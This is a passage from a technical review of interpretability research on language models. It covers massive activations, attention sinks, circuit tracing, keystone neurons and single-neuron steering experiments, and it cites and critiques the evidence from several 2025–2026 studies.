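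That MLP consists of gated neurons, whose values are SiLU(a) · b. For the tokens in question, SiLU(a) is close to a, so each neuron roughly multiplies two linear functions of the input. In the few output dimensions that become massive, one term dominates the sum over neurons:

output in dimension k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

Here x is the normalised input and λ_k is an unusually large constant that depends on the weights. All the affected dimensions share almost the same s, so they become massive together and in nearly fixed proportions.

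Normalisation gives x a squared length of 4,096, so (s · x)² is 4,096 times the squared cosine of the angle between x and s. It is about 3,300 for a cosine of 0.9 and about 10 for a cosine of 0.05. The sharp division comes from the inputs, because a few tokens align closely with s and nearly all others barely align with it. The formula itself has no threshold, so a token with an intermediate cosine would get an intermediate output.

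Subsequent layers typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the massive values persist until one or more late layers add nearly equal values of the opposite sign. The next table gives the layers, counted from 1, where the values appear and disappear. The last column shows how much of the vocabulary acquires massive activations when placed first in a text.

| Model | Layers | Values appear in | Values disappear in | Share of vocabulary affected |
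|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 | 99.65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27–28 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 | 99.93% |

Almost any token acquires massive activations in the first position, but the same tokens rarely do so later in a text. The exceptions are mostly rare characters whose embeddings barely changed during training.

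For delimiters, Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that the model approximates the isolation of the first token, which can attend only to itself. The embeddings of full stops and line breaks match the learned weights of the normalisation step unusually well, so the step gives them large values. In several early heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, and attention again acts almost like a fixed linear map. This account seems incomplete for Llama 2 7B, where only the first full stop or line break is affected even though later ones have the same embeddings.

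### One layer and one channel

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in Qwen3-4B, where the massive activations appear in layer 7. It also reports that the normalisation before the MLP already makes the first token's vector longer than the others, because it multiplies each dimension by a learned weight and the first token's values in this layer are concentrated in dimensions with large weights. The MLP then does most of the amplification. After that, the first token's vector keeps almost the same length and direction through the middle layers and across different texts.

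Shi and colleagues report such a layer in models of several families and sizes. But a single layer is not always the full explanation, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two for Qwen2.5 7B.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the approximation SiLU(a) ≈ a roughly holds in only one of the six models they examined. They propose a single dimension, or channel, of the MLP's input as a simpler trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is channel 894. For one random sequence of five tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. All other channels at the first token were below 2 in absolute value.

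When the value v in this channel is large, the MLP's output approaches v² times a fixed vector. Neurons whose gates respond negatively to the channel contribute almost nothing, because SiLU brings their gate values close to zero. Among the remaining neurons, neuron 1417 accounts for more than 99.9% of the total squared contribution, so the massive activation is essentially one neuron's output vector.

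To test the trigger, Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random vectors and swapped the largest value into channel 894. This produced massive activations in the output, but swapping the same value into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not. This is good evidence that a large value in channel 894 is enough to trigger the MLP, although the vectors resemble nothing that text produces. The output also grew with the inserted value, from about 40 to about 400 as they drew the random values from more extreme distributions. This is further evidence that the MLP is a graded amplifier whose usual inputs happen to lie far apart.

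### From extreme values to attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that draws much of the attention whatever its content. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how massive activations create one through the normalisation that precedes each attention step. Suppose the values 2,622 and 1,547 in Llama 2 7B belong to the first token, and 802 and 477 to a full stop. Normalisation first divides each vector by its root mean square, about 48 for the first token and 15 for the full stop, before applying its learned weights. This division turns the massive values into roughly 55 and 33 in both vectors, making the vectors nearly identical even though the first token's was about three times as long.

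Normalisation also shrinks the rest of the token's content to almost nothing. An ordinary value of 0.2 becomes about 0.004 at the first token, whereas at a token whose values have a root mean square of 0.5 it would become 0.4, about a hundred times as large.

An attention head compares the query vector at the current position with the key vector at each available position, and gives more attention to positions whose keys match the query better. The normalised vector at a massive token hardly varies, so its key hardly varies either. In some heads, the queries from ordinary tokens tend to lie closer to this key than to other keys, so the massive token becomes their default target, or sink. Other heads do not form a sink because their queries match ordinary keys better.

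Modest differences in attention scores can produce a strong attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that scores before softmax tend to be negative for ordinary tokens and slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. If the first token scores 1 and twenty others each score −3, softmax gives the first token 73% of the attention.

A head's softmax weights must add up to 1, so it always has to attend to something. A sink can let it do so with almost no effect. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the vectors that heads copy from the first token as close to zero, so a head that attends to that token adds little to the residual stream.

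The order of events fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the largest jump in massive activations comes two layers before the largest jump in attention to the first token in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same depth in Llama. But it also concludes that the causal link depends on the architecture. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the sink is less reliably the token with the largest activations in models that combine linear attention with ordinary attention.

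### Removing the MLP's output at the first token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the causal link by setting the MLP's output to zero at the first token only, in the layers where massive activations appear. Attention still updated that token, and the MLP still processed all other tokens.

They measured two effects. The sink rate is the share of heads in a layer that give the first token at least 30% of the attention on average. The other measure, matrix entropy, describes how evenly the token vectors spread over different directions. Stacking the vectors as rows of a matrix and computing its singular values σ_j gives

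H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j, with p_j = σ_j² / Σ_i σ_i²

If one direction contains almost all the squared length, H is close to zero. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call this state compression.

Removing the MLP's output in the first layer of Llama 3 8B reduced the sink rate to zero, from a normal range of 0.85 to 1.0. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the first token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others.

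The result was less simple in Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M, which develop their massive activations in more than one stage. Removing only one stage partly reduced compression. Eliminating the compression required removing the MLP's output in two layers of Qwen2 7B and four layers of Pythia-410M. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also mention cases where sinks persisted after the compression was gone. When they clipped the massive values in Pythia-410M to progressively lower limits, entropy rose and sinks generally weakened, though the sinks responded less predictably than entropy did.

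In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector also ends up longer than the others, but for a different reason. All the vectors start out long, and the model shortens all but the first. Removing the step that lengthens the first token's vector in other models would therefore not address the cause in Gemma 7B.

The link between massive activations and compression is partly a matter of arithmetic. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

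σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where M is the squared length of the first token's vector, R is the total for all the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with it. Suppose the first token has length 1,000 and 100 other tokens have length 1, all at right angles to one another. The entropy of the whole matrix is about 0.002 bits. Without the first token, it is 6.6 bits, the maximum for 100 tokens. One long vector can therefore make the matrix look compressed even if the other tokens are as varied as possible.

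This weakens the same paper's broader theory, which divides the network into stages of mixing, compression and refinement. Massive activations do distinguish the middle layers, and classifiers trained on each layer's vectors work best between 25% and 75% of the network's depth. But the low entropy doesn't show that the model compresses ordinary tokens in those layers.

### Setting the values to zero or to their average

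Sun, Chen and colleagues changed only the massive values, in the layer where those values first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Change | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| | set to the average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
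| | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | set to the average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so the models lost essentially all their ability. Zeroing an equal number of values near the median had no effect.

The average works as a replacement because the values hardly vary between texts. In Llama 2 13B, the largest value has a mean of −1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6. The later layers depend on the value being present but make no noticeable use of its small variations. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare the value to a bias, the constant term in a linear layer.

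Zeroing can do so much damage because it affects more than the first token. Every later token attends to the first token in many heads, so changing its usual key changes their attention too. Substituting the average leaves each token in its usual mode, so it tests whether the exact value matters but not whether the sorting does. Zeroing overrides the sorting in only one direction, and it may leave the first token in a state that no text would produce.

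### Whether massive activations are useful or an artefact

Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that models trained with explicit bias vectors in attention do not develop massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested other designs by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens each. Their sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which some position in the first half of the text gets more than 30% of the attention on average.

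| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gates that depend on the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
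| Single linear layer in place of each MLP | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |

The second to fourth designs mostly keep their sinks while the largest value falls by a factor of 7 to 42. In the model trained only on later positions, sinks become rarer while the largest value rises tenfold. Sinks and very large values can therefore change independently, and the models without very large values predict text just as well. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening the gradients that flow through attention's value vectors in training also suppresses massive activations while sinks persist.

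Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations are a by-product of the standard normalisation, while sinks act as a makeshift gate that lets heads ignore distant text. Sinks nearly disappear in the model with real gates, which supports this. In a small pilot in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate cut the largest values from 74.9 to 36.2 but barely changed the amount of attention going to sinks. The effect on sinks may therefore depend on the kind of gate and the model.

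Other researchers argue that massive activations have a function. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether they arise because one residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. He trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with two streams. Layers could write to and erase from a scratch stream, but could only add to a protected stream, which the model used to make its predictions. If the conflict between the two roles caused massive activations, the protected stream should have stayed free of them.

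The feature still appeared in the larger model, where one dimension of the protected stream was on average 7.0 times the size of the median dimension, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. That dimension's values were 3.36 times as large at the first token as on average over all tokens, and a stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised this ratio to 4.69. The smaller model showed the same pattern. Vemula concludes that models rebuild the feature because they need it.

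That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A dimension 28 times the median is far below the factor of about 1,000 in the original definition. In the standard model it was also about as large at the first token as elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), so there was hardly a first-token massive activation to rebuild. The protected stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a map that copies it exactly at the start of training, and the outlier is in dimension 22 of both, so it could have been carried over without serving any purpose. Normalising queries and keys in an otherwise standard model reduced the first-token ratio to 0.13 with similar perplexity, which favours the artefact view. Vemula trained each design only once and acknowledges that the models are small.

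Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a different benefit. In the spline view, a large value can push a token's vector far from the boundaries between tiles. Small changes to the input are then less likely to move it across one, so the output should be more stable. During the training of Pythia-1.4B, large activations grew at about the same time as the number of nearby boundaries fell and the model became more resistant to small adversarial changes to the token embeddings.

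They also zeroed the largest activations. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing four of them cut accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0% and the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random activations instead gave 63.7% and 57.3%. In Pythia-160M, zeroing six of the largest cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1% and the share of surviving predictions from 6.6% to 1.0%.

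Zeroing the values also ruined ordinary accuracy, so the loss of stability may be a symptom of general damage. Replacing the values with their average, or adding a control that does equal damage, would separate a specific effect on stability from general damage. The mathematical argument also covers only networks without attention or normalisation, as Fahradyan and colleagues note. Normalisation matters here because it limits every value to at most the square root of the vector's dimension, however large the value was before.

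They also find large activations at every token in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, not just at a few special tokens. Some of these may be what Sun, Chen and colleagues call outlier features, dimensions with fairly large values across many tokens. In Llama 2 7B and 13B, those dimensions did not overlap with the ones that had massive activations.

Trained models may rely on sinks more than is ideal. Shi and colleagues tried a milder intervention, masking some of the dimensions that keep the massive token's direction fixed when it enters attention. This weakened the sinks without removing them, and it raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five tests from 64.4% to 64.9% with no further training. The gain is small, but it suggests that the model does not need its sinks at full strength.

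### A sharp division that depends mostly on position

Massive activations form separate groups more clearly than any of the neurons in the earlier cases. In Llama 2 13B, the first token has activation values above 700, and no other values in the layer come close. The boundary is less distinct in models such as Mixtral.

Models also process the groups differently, at least in the middle layers. At a massive token, normalisation makes the input to each step almost constant. Changing the token's remaining content therefore has little effect on the outputs of attention and the MLPs there, whereas at an ordinary token it changes them.

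Placing a token first causes it to have massive activations, which it usually lacks when placed later. The early MLP is necessary for this in Llama 3 8B, and a single input channel is enough to trigger the corresponding MLP in Llama 3.2 1B. A full test of whether this channel controls later processing would raise it on an ordinary mid-sentence token while the whole model runs, then check whether later layers treat the token as a constant and later heads attend to it.

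The zeroing experiments show that performance depends on tokens with massive activations keeping their special state. They don't establish that performance would suffer if ordinary tokens entered that state, although losing most of those tokens' content would presumably harm predictions. The retrained models show that a model can perform well without developing massive activations.

This is therefore close to a discrete pathway, but it does not sort tokens by the kind of processing they need. Nearly any token takes this pathway when it comes first, and its content then hardly matters. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B puts one token on this pathway and leaves the other 999 on the ordinary one, even though they differ in meaning and grammar.

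## Whether circuits for different predictions are separate

A dense model could also have pathways that run through many layers, such as one chain of attention heads and neurons for verb agreement and another for geography. Researchers look for these chains by tracing circuits. If circuits for different kinds of prediction shared few parts, each kind might have its own pathway.

### Tracing a circuit for verb agreement

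Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "are" and "is" after "The parents". They summarised the choice in one number, m, which is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Each MLP neuron then got the score

score = (v − v′) · ∂m/∂v

Here v is the neuron's value on "The parents", v′ is its value on "The parent", and ∂m/∂v estimates how much m changes per unit of change in the neuron. A neuron whose value goes from 1 to 3 and raises m by 0.2 per unit scores 0.4. Arora and colleagues computed ∂m/∂v for all neurons in one pass by treating the model as linear around each text, freezing its attention weights, normalisation scales and SiLU gating factors.

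They averaged the scores over 300 pairs of sentences, kept the neurons with the highest scores, and held all the others at their average values. They then evaluated the circuit on 40 new pairs with two measures:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

The value m_none is m measured with every neuron held at its average, m_circuit with only the circuit varying, and m_rest with only the other neurons varying. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 4 in the intact model, m_none is 0, m_circuit is 3.6 and m_rest is 0.2, then the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.05.

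About 100 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 brought both measures close to perfect, averaged over four types of sentence. The circuits were about 100 times as large when Arora and colleagues scored the dimensions of the MLPs' outputs instead of the neurons.

This method finds only neurons whose values differ between two similar inputs, so it can miss others that the prediction needs. A neuron with the same value on "The parents" and "The parent" scores zero even if the model depends on it heavily, and holding it at its average may hardly change its value. The attention heads also keep working throughout. Two circuits of 100 neurons could therefore share no neurons and still both depend on the same thousands of neurons outside them.

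### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. They had no paired sentence, so they multiplied each neuron's value by its slope, using the sum of the five highest logits as m. They kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum, then picked 23 of them by hand, using machine-written descriptions of what activates each one.

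The 23 neurons fall into six clusters. Six neurons relate to the word "capital", six to "state", two to Dallas and two to Texas. Four promote the name of a capital, and three promote "Austin". The labels are approximate, since one "Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'".

To test the clusters, Arora and colleagues multiplied the values of all neurons in a cluster by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each cluster. This changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state". When they suppressed the Texas cluster, the model named the capitals of other states, as one would expect if it gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. But a factor of −4 reverses the sign of a neuron's value and quadruples its size, which may never happen on real text. The steering therefore shows that the neurons can influence each step, but it is weaker evidence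 of how much they normally do.

One neuron in this circuit, neuron 8079 in layer 23, also contributes to other answers. It has the highest score among the neurons that promote the name of a capital. Arora and colleagues scaled it by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same form, and for most of the questions they could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Circuits for two different capitals would thus share this neuron but differ in the neurons for the state and the city.

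### Eight components for one prediction

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) reports even smaller circuits. He trained a model with the layout of GPT-2 Small and divided it into 46,080 components. Each is an MLP neuron or an attention channel (one of the 64 numbers that a head passes on). As with Balogh's division of the last MLP, the components' direct contributions to a token's logit add up exactly.

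Most of these contributions cancel, so the size of a circuit depends on whether one takes their signs into account. Suppose five components each add 2 to a logit, 1,000 others each add 0.1, and another 1,000 each subtract 0.1. The net total is 10, and the first five components supply all of it. Ignoring signs, the total is 210, and reaching 90% of it takes 1,795 components. On real predictions, Oskin needed a median of 53 components to reach 90% of the net total and 23,971 to reach 90% of the total without signs.

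A small net count could be an artefact of the cancellation, so Oskin also ran the model with most components removed. Removing the 13 largest contributors was typically enough to change the prediction, even though the remaining components made up for about half of the expected loss in the logit. To find a set of components sufficient for the prediction, he kept those whose removal changes it and set all others at that position to zero. He then restored the components these needed as inputs until the model predicted the same token again, and finally removed every component the model didn't need for that prediction.

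The median set of components that reproduced the predicted token had eight members. Across 115 predictions, eight randomly chosen components never reproduced the token, and the eight largest contributors did so in 7% of cases. Oskin had already excluded the 12% of predictions that the model got from the token's embedding alone. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the sets had between two and sixteen components.

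These sets are small partly because the test is lenient. Oskin zeroed components at only one position, so attention could still use whatever the intact model had computed at earlier positions. The predicted token had to remain the most likely one, but its probability could change. He also used only predictions with a probability of at least 0.3, and less confident ones involve more components. He traced all the components that feed into a prediction's circuit, directly or through others, and found that they made up 1% to 3% of the model.

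### How much two circuits overlap

Oskin repeated the search for the same predictions from random starting sets. The overlap with the original results was 0.31 by the measure used earlier for experts (components in common divided by components in either set). About half of the pairs shared at least half of their components, but a fifth shared none. The model therefore often has several sets of components that could each produce the same token.

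If two circuits for the same prediction can be completely different, then finding different circuits for "Austin" and "blue" doesn't show that the model uses separate pathways for those predictions.

In a closer comparison, Oskin used pairs of positions that had the same last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. For each candidate token, he listed the 16 components that promoted it most. He then compared the lists for the same token in both contexts, and the lists for the two candidate tokens at the same position.

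| Model | Same token, two contexts | Rival tokens, one position |
|---|---|---|
| Oskin's own model | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.19 |

For two lists of 16, an overlap of 0.33 means that eight components appear in both, and 0.14 means that four do. The components a model uses therefore depend partly on the predicted token. They also differ substantially when the model predicts the same token in another context, and in GPT-2 Small the overlap is almost equal for same-token and different-token predictions.

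The losing token's circuit also stays active. Its 16 strongest promoters still gave the token 48% to 73% of the support they gave it in the context where it won. Oskin looked for components that specifically suppress the losing token and found none. The winning token received more support. If the model had sorted the position into one of two pathways, one would expect the other pathway to be mostly inactive.

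Components also recur across many predictions. Oskin listed the 20 largest contributors to each of 1.5 million predictions, and 54% of all components appeared on at least 20 of the lists. Most promote a family of related tokens, such as first names or units of measurement, and only about 0.1% promote a single token. Some reuse is unavoidable because there are far more predictions than components. Evidence for pathways would have to come from the pattern of reuse, with predictions falling into groups that share many components internally and few with each other.

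Circuits with different connections might still compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for rare and common words had partly different connections but were almost interchangeable.

### Parts that every prediction uses

A bigram prediction is a guess at the next token from the current token alone, such as "York" after "New". In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the parts of a model that are enough to make these predictions. They froze the model's weights and trained a mask that set some of them to zero. The training objective favoured masks that reproduced the bigram probabilities while keeping few weights. They kept all the embedding and normalisation weights.

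In Pythia 1B, a mask that kept 0.17% of the remaining weights produced token losses that correlated at 0.959 with those of true bigram predictions. The full model's losses correlate at only 0.632, because the model also uses earlier context. Accuracy levelled off at about 10 million weights in models of every size. The largest share of these weights is in the first MLP, where the token's vector turns sharply from representing the current token towards representing the next.

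Removing these few weights badly damages the full model's predictions. Chang and Bergen also found that these weights overlap significantly with those that a pruning method keeps to preserve overall performance. So predictions that depend heavily on context still seem to need this basic mapping.

Chang and Bergen's result doesn't prove that every token uses the same weights, because they trained one mask for all tokens and so had to get a common set. Within that set, "New" and "of" might still activate different neurons. They also found bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, although with lower correlations, so the existence of a subnetwork is weaker evidence than the damage from removing it.

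Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched directly for neurons that are active whatever the task, counting rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons too. They ran each model on four prompts (general knowledge, mathematics, code and a multilingual task) and kept the neurons that were among the most active in their block on all four. From these they selected a small top fraction whose removal disabled the model, and called them keystone neurons.

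Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 90 keystone neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced the model's scores on all four benchmarks to 0 and raised its perplexity on web text from 11.8 to 522. Zeroing 90 random neurons left perplexity at 11.8. Five different groups of prompts produced similar sets of keystone neurons, with an average overlap of 74% to 97%, depending on the model.

A score of 0 may exaggerate what a model has lost. In Qwen3-8B, removing 126 keystone neurons also brought every score to 0, but perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. MMLU, one of the benchmarks, has four answer options per question, so random answers would score about 25%. The model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form, though it could still predict ordinary text fairly well.

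Replacing the keystone neurons' values in Llama with their averages did as much harm as setting them to zero, whereas replacing massive activations with their average did no harm. So the changes in the keystone neurons' values from token to token evidently matter.

Keystone neurons are compatible with Oskin's small circuits. Ji and colleagues disabled keystone neurons at every position and throughout a long answer, whereas Oskin disabled components at one position and left the other positions intact. A prediction can require only eight active components at its own position and still depend on keystone neurons at other positions.

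Much of what each layer does is also the same for every token, and the circuits Oskin traced operate in addition to this shared processing. He fitted a single linear map to each layer of his model, attention included. Measured by length, the map accounts for 74% of what a layer typically adds to the residual stream. Measured by squared length, which is closer to the usual share of explained variance, the figure is about 55%. When he replaced one layer's output with the map's output at the position of interest, the top prediction stayed the same in a median of 92% of cases.

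### The closure test

A model might still contain a group of components that works only on certain inputs. Researchers can look for such a group by recording which components are active together, but components that respond to the same thing can be active together even if the model doesn't need them. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) therefore uses joint activity only to propose groups, then tests them by ablation.

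Xu ran each model on 2,000 texts and recorded how strongly each head concentrated its attention on a single position. A head counted as active if this value was above its own median, so every head was active on half of the texts. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how well each head's state predicted the others', and a clustering method to group strongly linked heads.

The closure test sets the heads in one group to zero. The group passes only if removing it raises the loss, reduces accuracy and lowers the logit of the correct token, and if at least one of these effects clearly exceeds the effect of removing random groups of the same size. If the group is thought to serve only certain inputs, removing it should harm predictions on those inputs and have little effect on the rest.

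| Model and texts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change with random heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial patterns | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, artificial patterns | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | pass |
| OLMoE, matching natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | fail |
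| OLMoE, other natural text | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | fail |

Xu found no useful groups of heads in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, across all 2,000 natural texts. He then sorted the texts into four sets by which experts the routers had chosen, and one set of 637 texts showed a clear structure. None of ten random divisions of the texts produced structure as strong. From this set he took a group of 22 heads, which seemed to be a circuit for texts that follow a particular route through the experts.

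Removing these heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on the matching texts and by 1.25 on the others. If the model had needed the heads for the matching texts, the loss there should have risen. Compensation by other components could hide the damage, but it would not normally improve predictions. It also wouldn't explain why removal helped more on texts that the heads were not supposed to serve. The heads were active together, but this did not indicate a circuit that the matching texts depended on.

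Xu interprets the 22 heads as mostly adding noise. They might also make the model too confident. Before removing them, the average loss was 4.20 on the matching texts and 7.65 on the others. Lower confidence would help most where the model was most often confidently wrong.

The correct token's logit is a less reliable measure than Xu suggests. In Pythia on natural text, it fell by 3.0 while the loss rose by only 0.05, so the logits of rival tokens must have fallen by nearly as much. Oskin avoids this problem by measuring the correct token's lead over its strongest rival. In OLMoE, the logit fell by 1.52 on the matching texts. This counts as damage under Xu's criteria, although Xu describes it as a change in the wrong direction. The evidence for the failure in OLMoE is therefore the loss, which improved, and accuracy, which hardly changed.

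The four groups that passed are in dense models, and the strongest evidence comes from natural text. Removing ten heads in the first two layers of OLMo cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, and removing nine heads in the first four layers of Pythia cut it from 27.9% to 21.1%. Xu's general protocol draws the random heads from the whole model, so part of the contrast with removing random heads may reflect the importance of early layers. The tests on artificial patterns are harder to interpret because the intact OLMo predicted only 1% of the tokens correctly.

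Passing the tests also has a narrower meaning for these groups. Xu did not tie them to a subset of the texts, so the tests compared important heads with random heads, not matching inputs with other inputs. The results show that joint activity can be used to find heads the model depends on, but not that the model depends on those heads only for some texts.

### One neuron that changes a whole response

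The evidence so far gives little reason to think that circuits are separate, but a single neuron can still push a model from one behaviour to another. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, describes two such cases, one involving language and the other arithmetic. (This is Hongliang Liu, not the Liu who studied rare tokens.)

Liu compared activations on contrasting prompts to find candidate neurons. He then added a multiple of a neuron's output vector to the residual stream while the model wrote its response. If g is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream, and the two are initially at right angles, the cosine between the new residual stream and the neuron's vector is

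cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

An added vector 31% as long as the residual stream gives a cosine of about 0.30, and one of equal length gives about 0.71. Liu used this cosine to measure the dose. If the dose is too large, the output collapses into repetition or nonsense.

In Qwen3-4B, neuron 347 in layer 25 switched the response from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts, even when the prompt asked for English only. At cosines from 0.30 to 0.70, the switch came with the first generated token. At lower cosines it was delayed, by 96 tokens at 0.20, and below about 0.18 it did not happen.

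The arithmetic case used neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. On prompts of the form "a + b =", the model switched from giving the sum to giving the product at a cosine of about 0.3. The product never appeared in the first six generated tokens at any dose, but it typically appeared by the eighth. Ten random neurons from the same layer never caused a switch at comparable doses, and neither did ten random neurons in the language case.

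The neurons select a behaviour that other parts of the model carry out. Liu's intervention adds the same direction for 3 + 4 as for 5 + 2, so the direction can't contain both products, 12 and 10, and the rest of the model has to do the multiplication.

These neurons come closer to being control neurons than any in GPT-2 Small. However, the interventions push the cosine far from its ordinary value, which is usually close to zero. The experiments therefore show that adding the vector is enough to cause the switch, but not that the model normally uses the neuron to choose a language or an operation.

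The second reservation is that the switch applies to a whole response rather than to individual tokens, as routing does. Liu pushed the residual stream in the same direction at every generated token, so the intervention did not distinguish between tokens within a response. When he stopped pushing, the arithmetic mostly returned to addition, but the responses in Chinese mostly stayed in Chinese. The Chinese text already generated explains this persistence. When Liu gave the model a Chinese opening without any intervention, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

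A model could write a whole response in Chinese while processing every token the same way it does in English, with only the content of the vectors changed. To show routing, an experimenter would have to change the neuron's value at a single position and find that later layers apply a different map only to that token.
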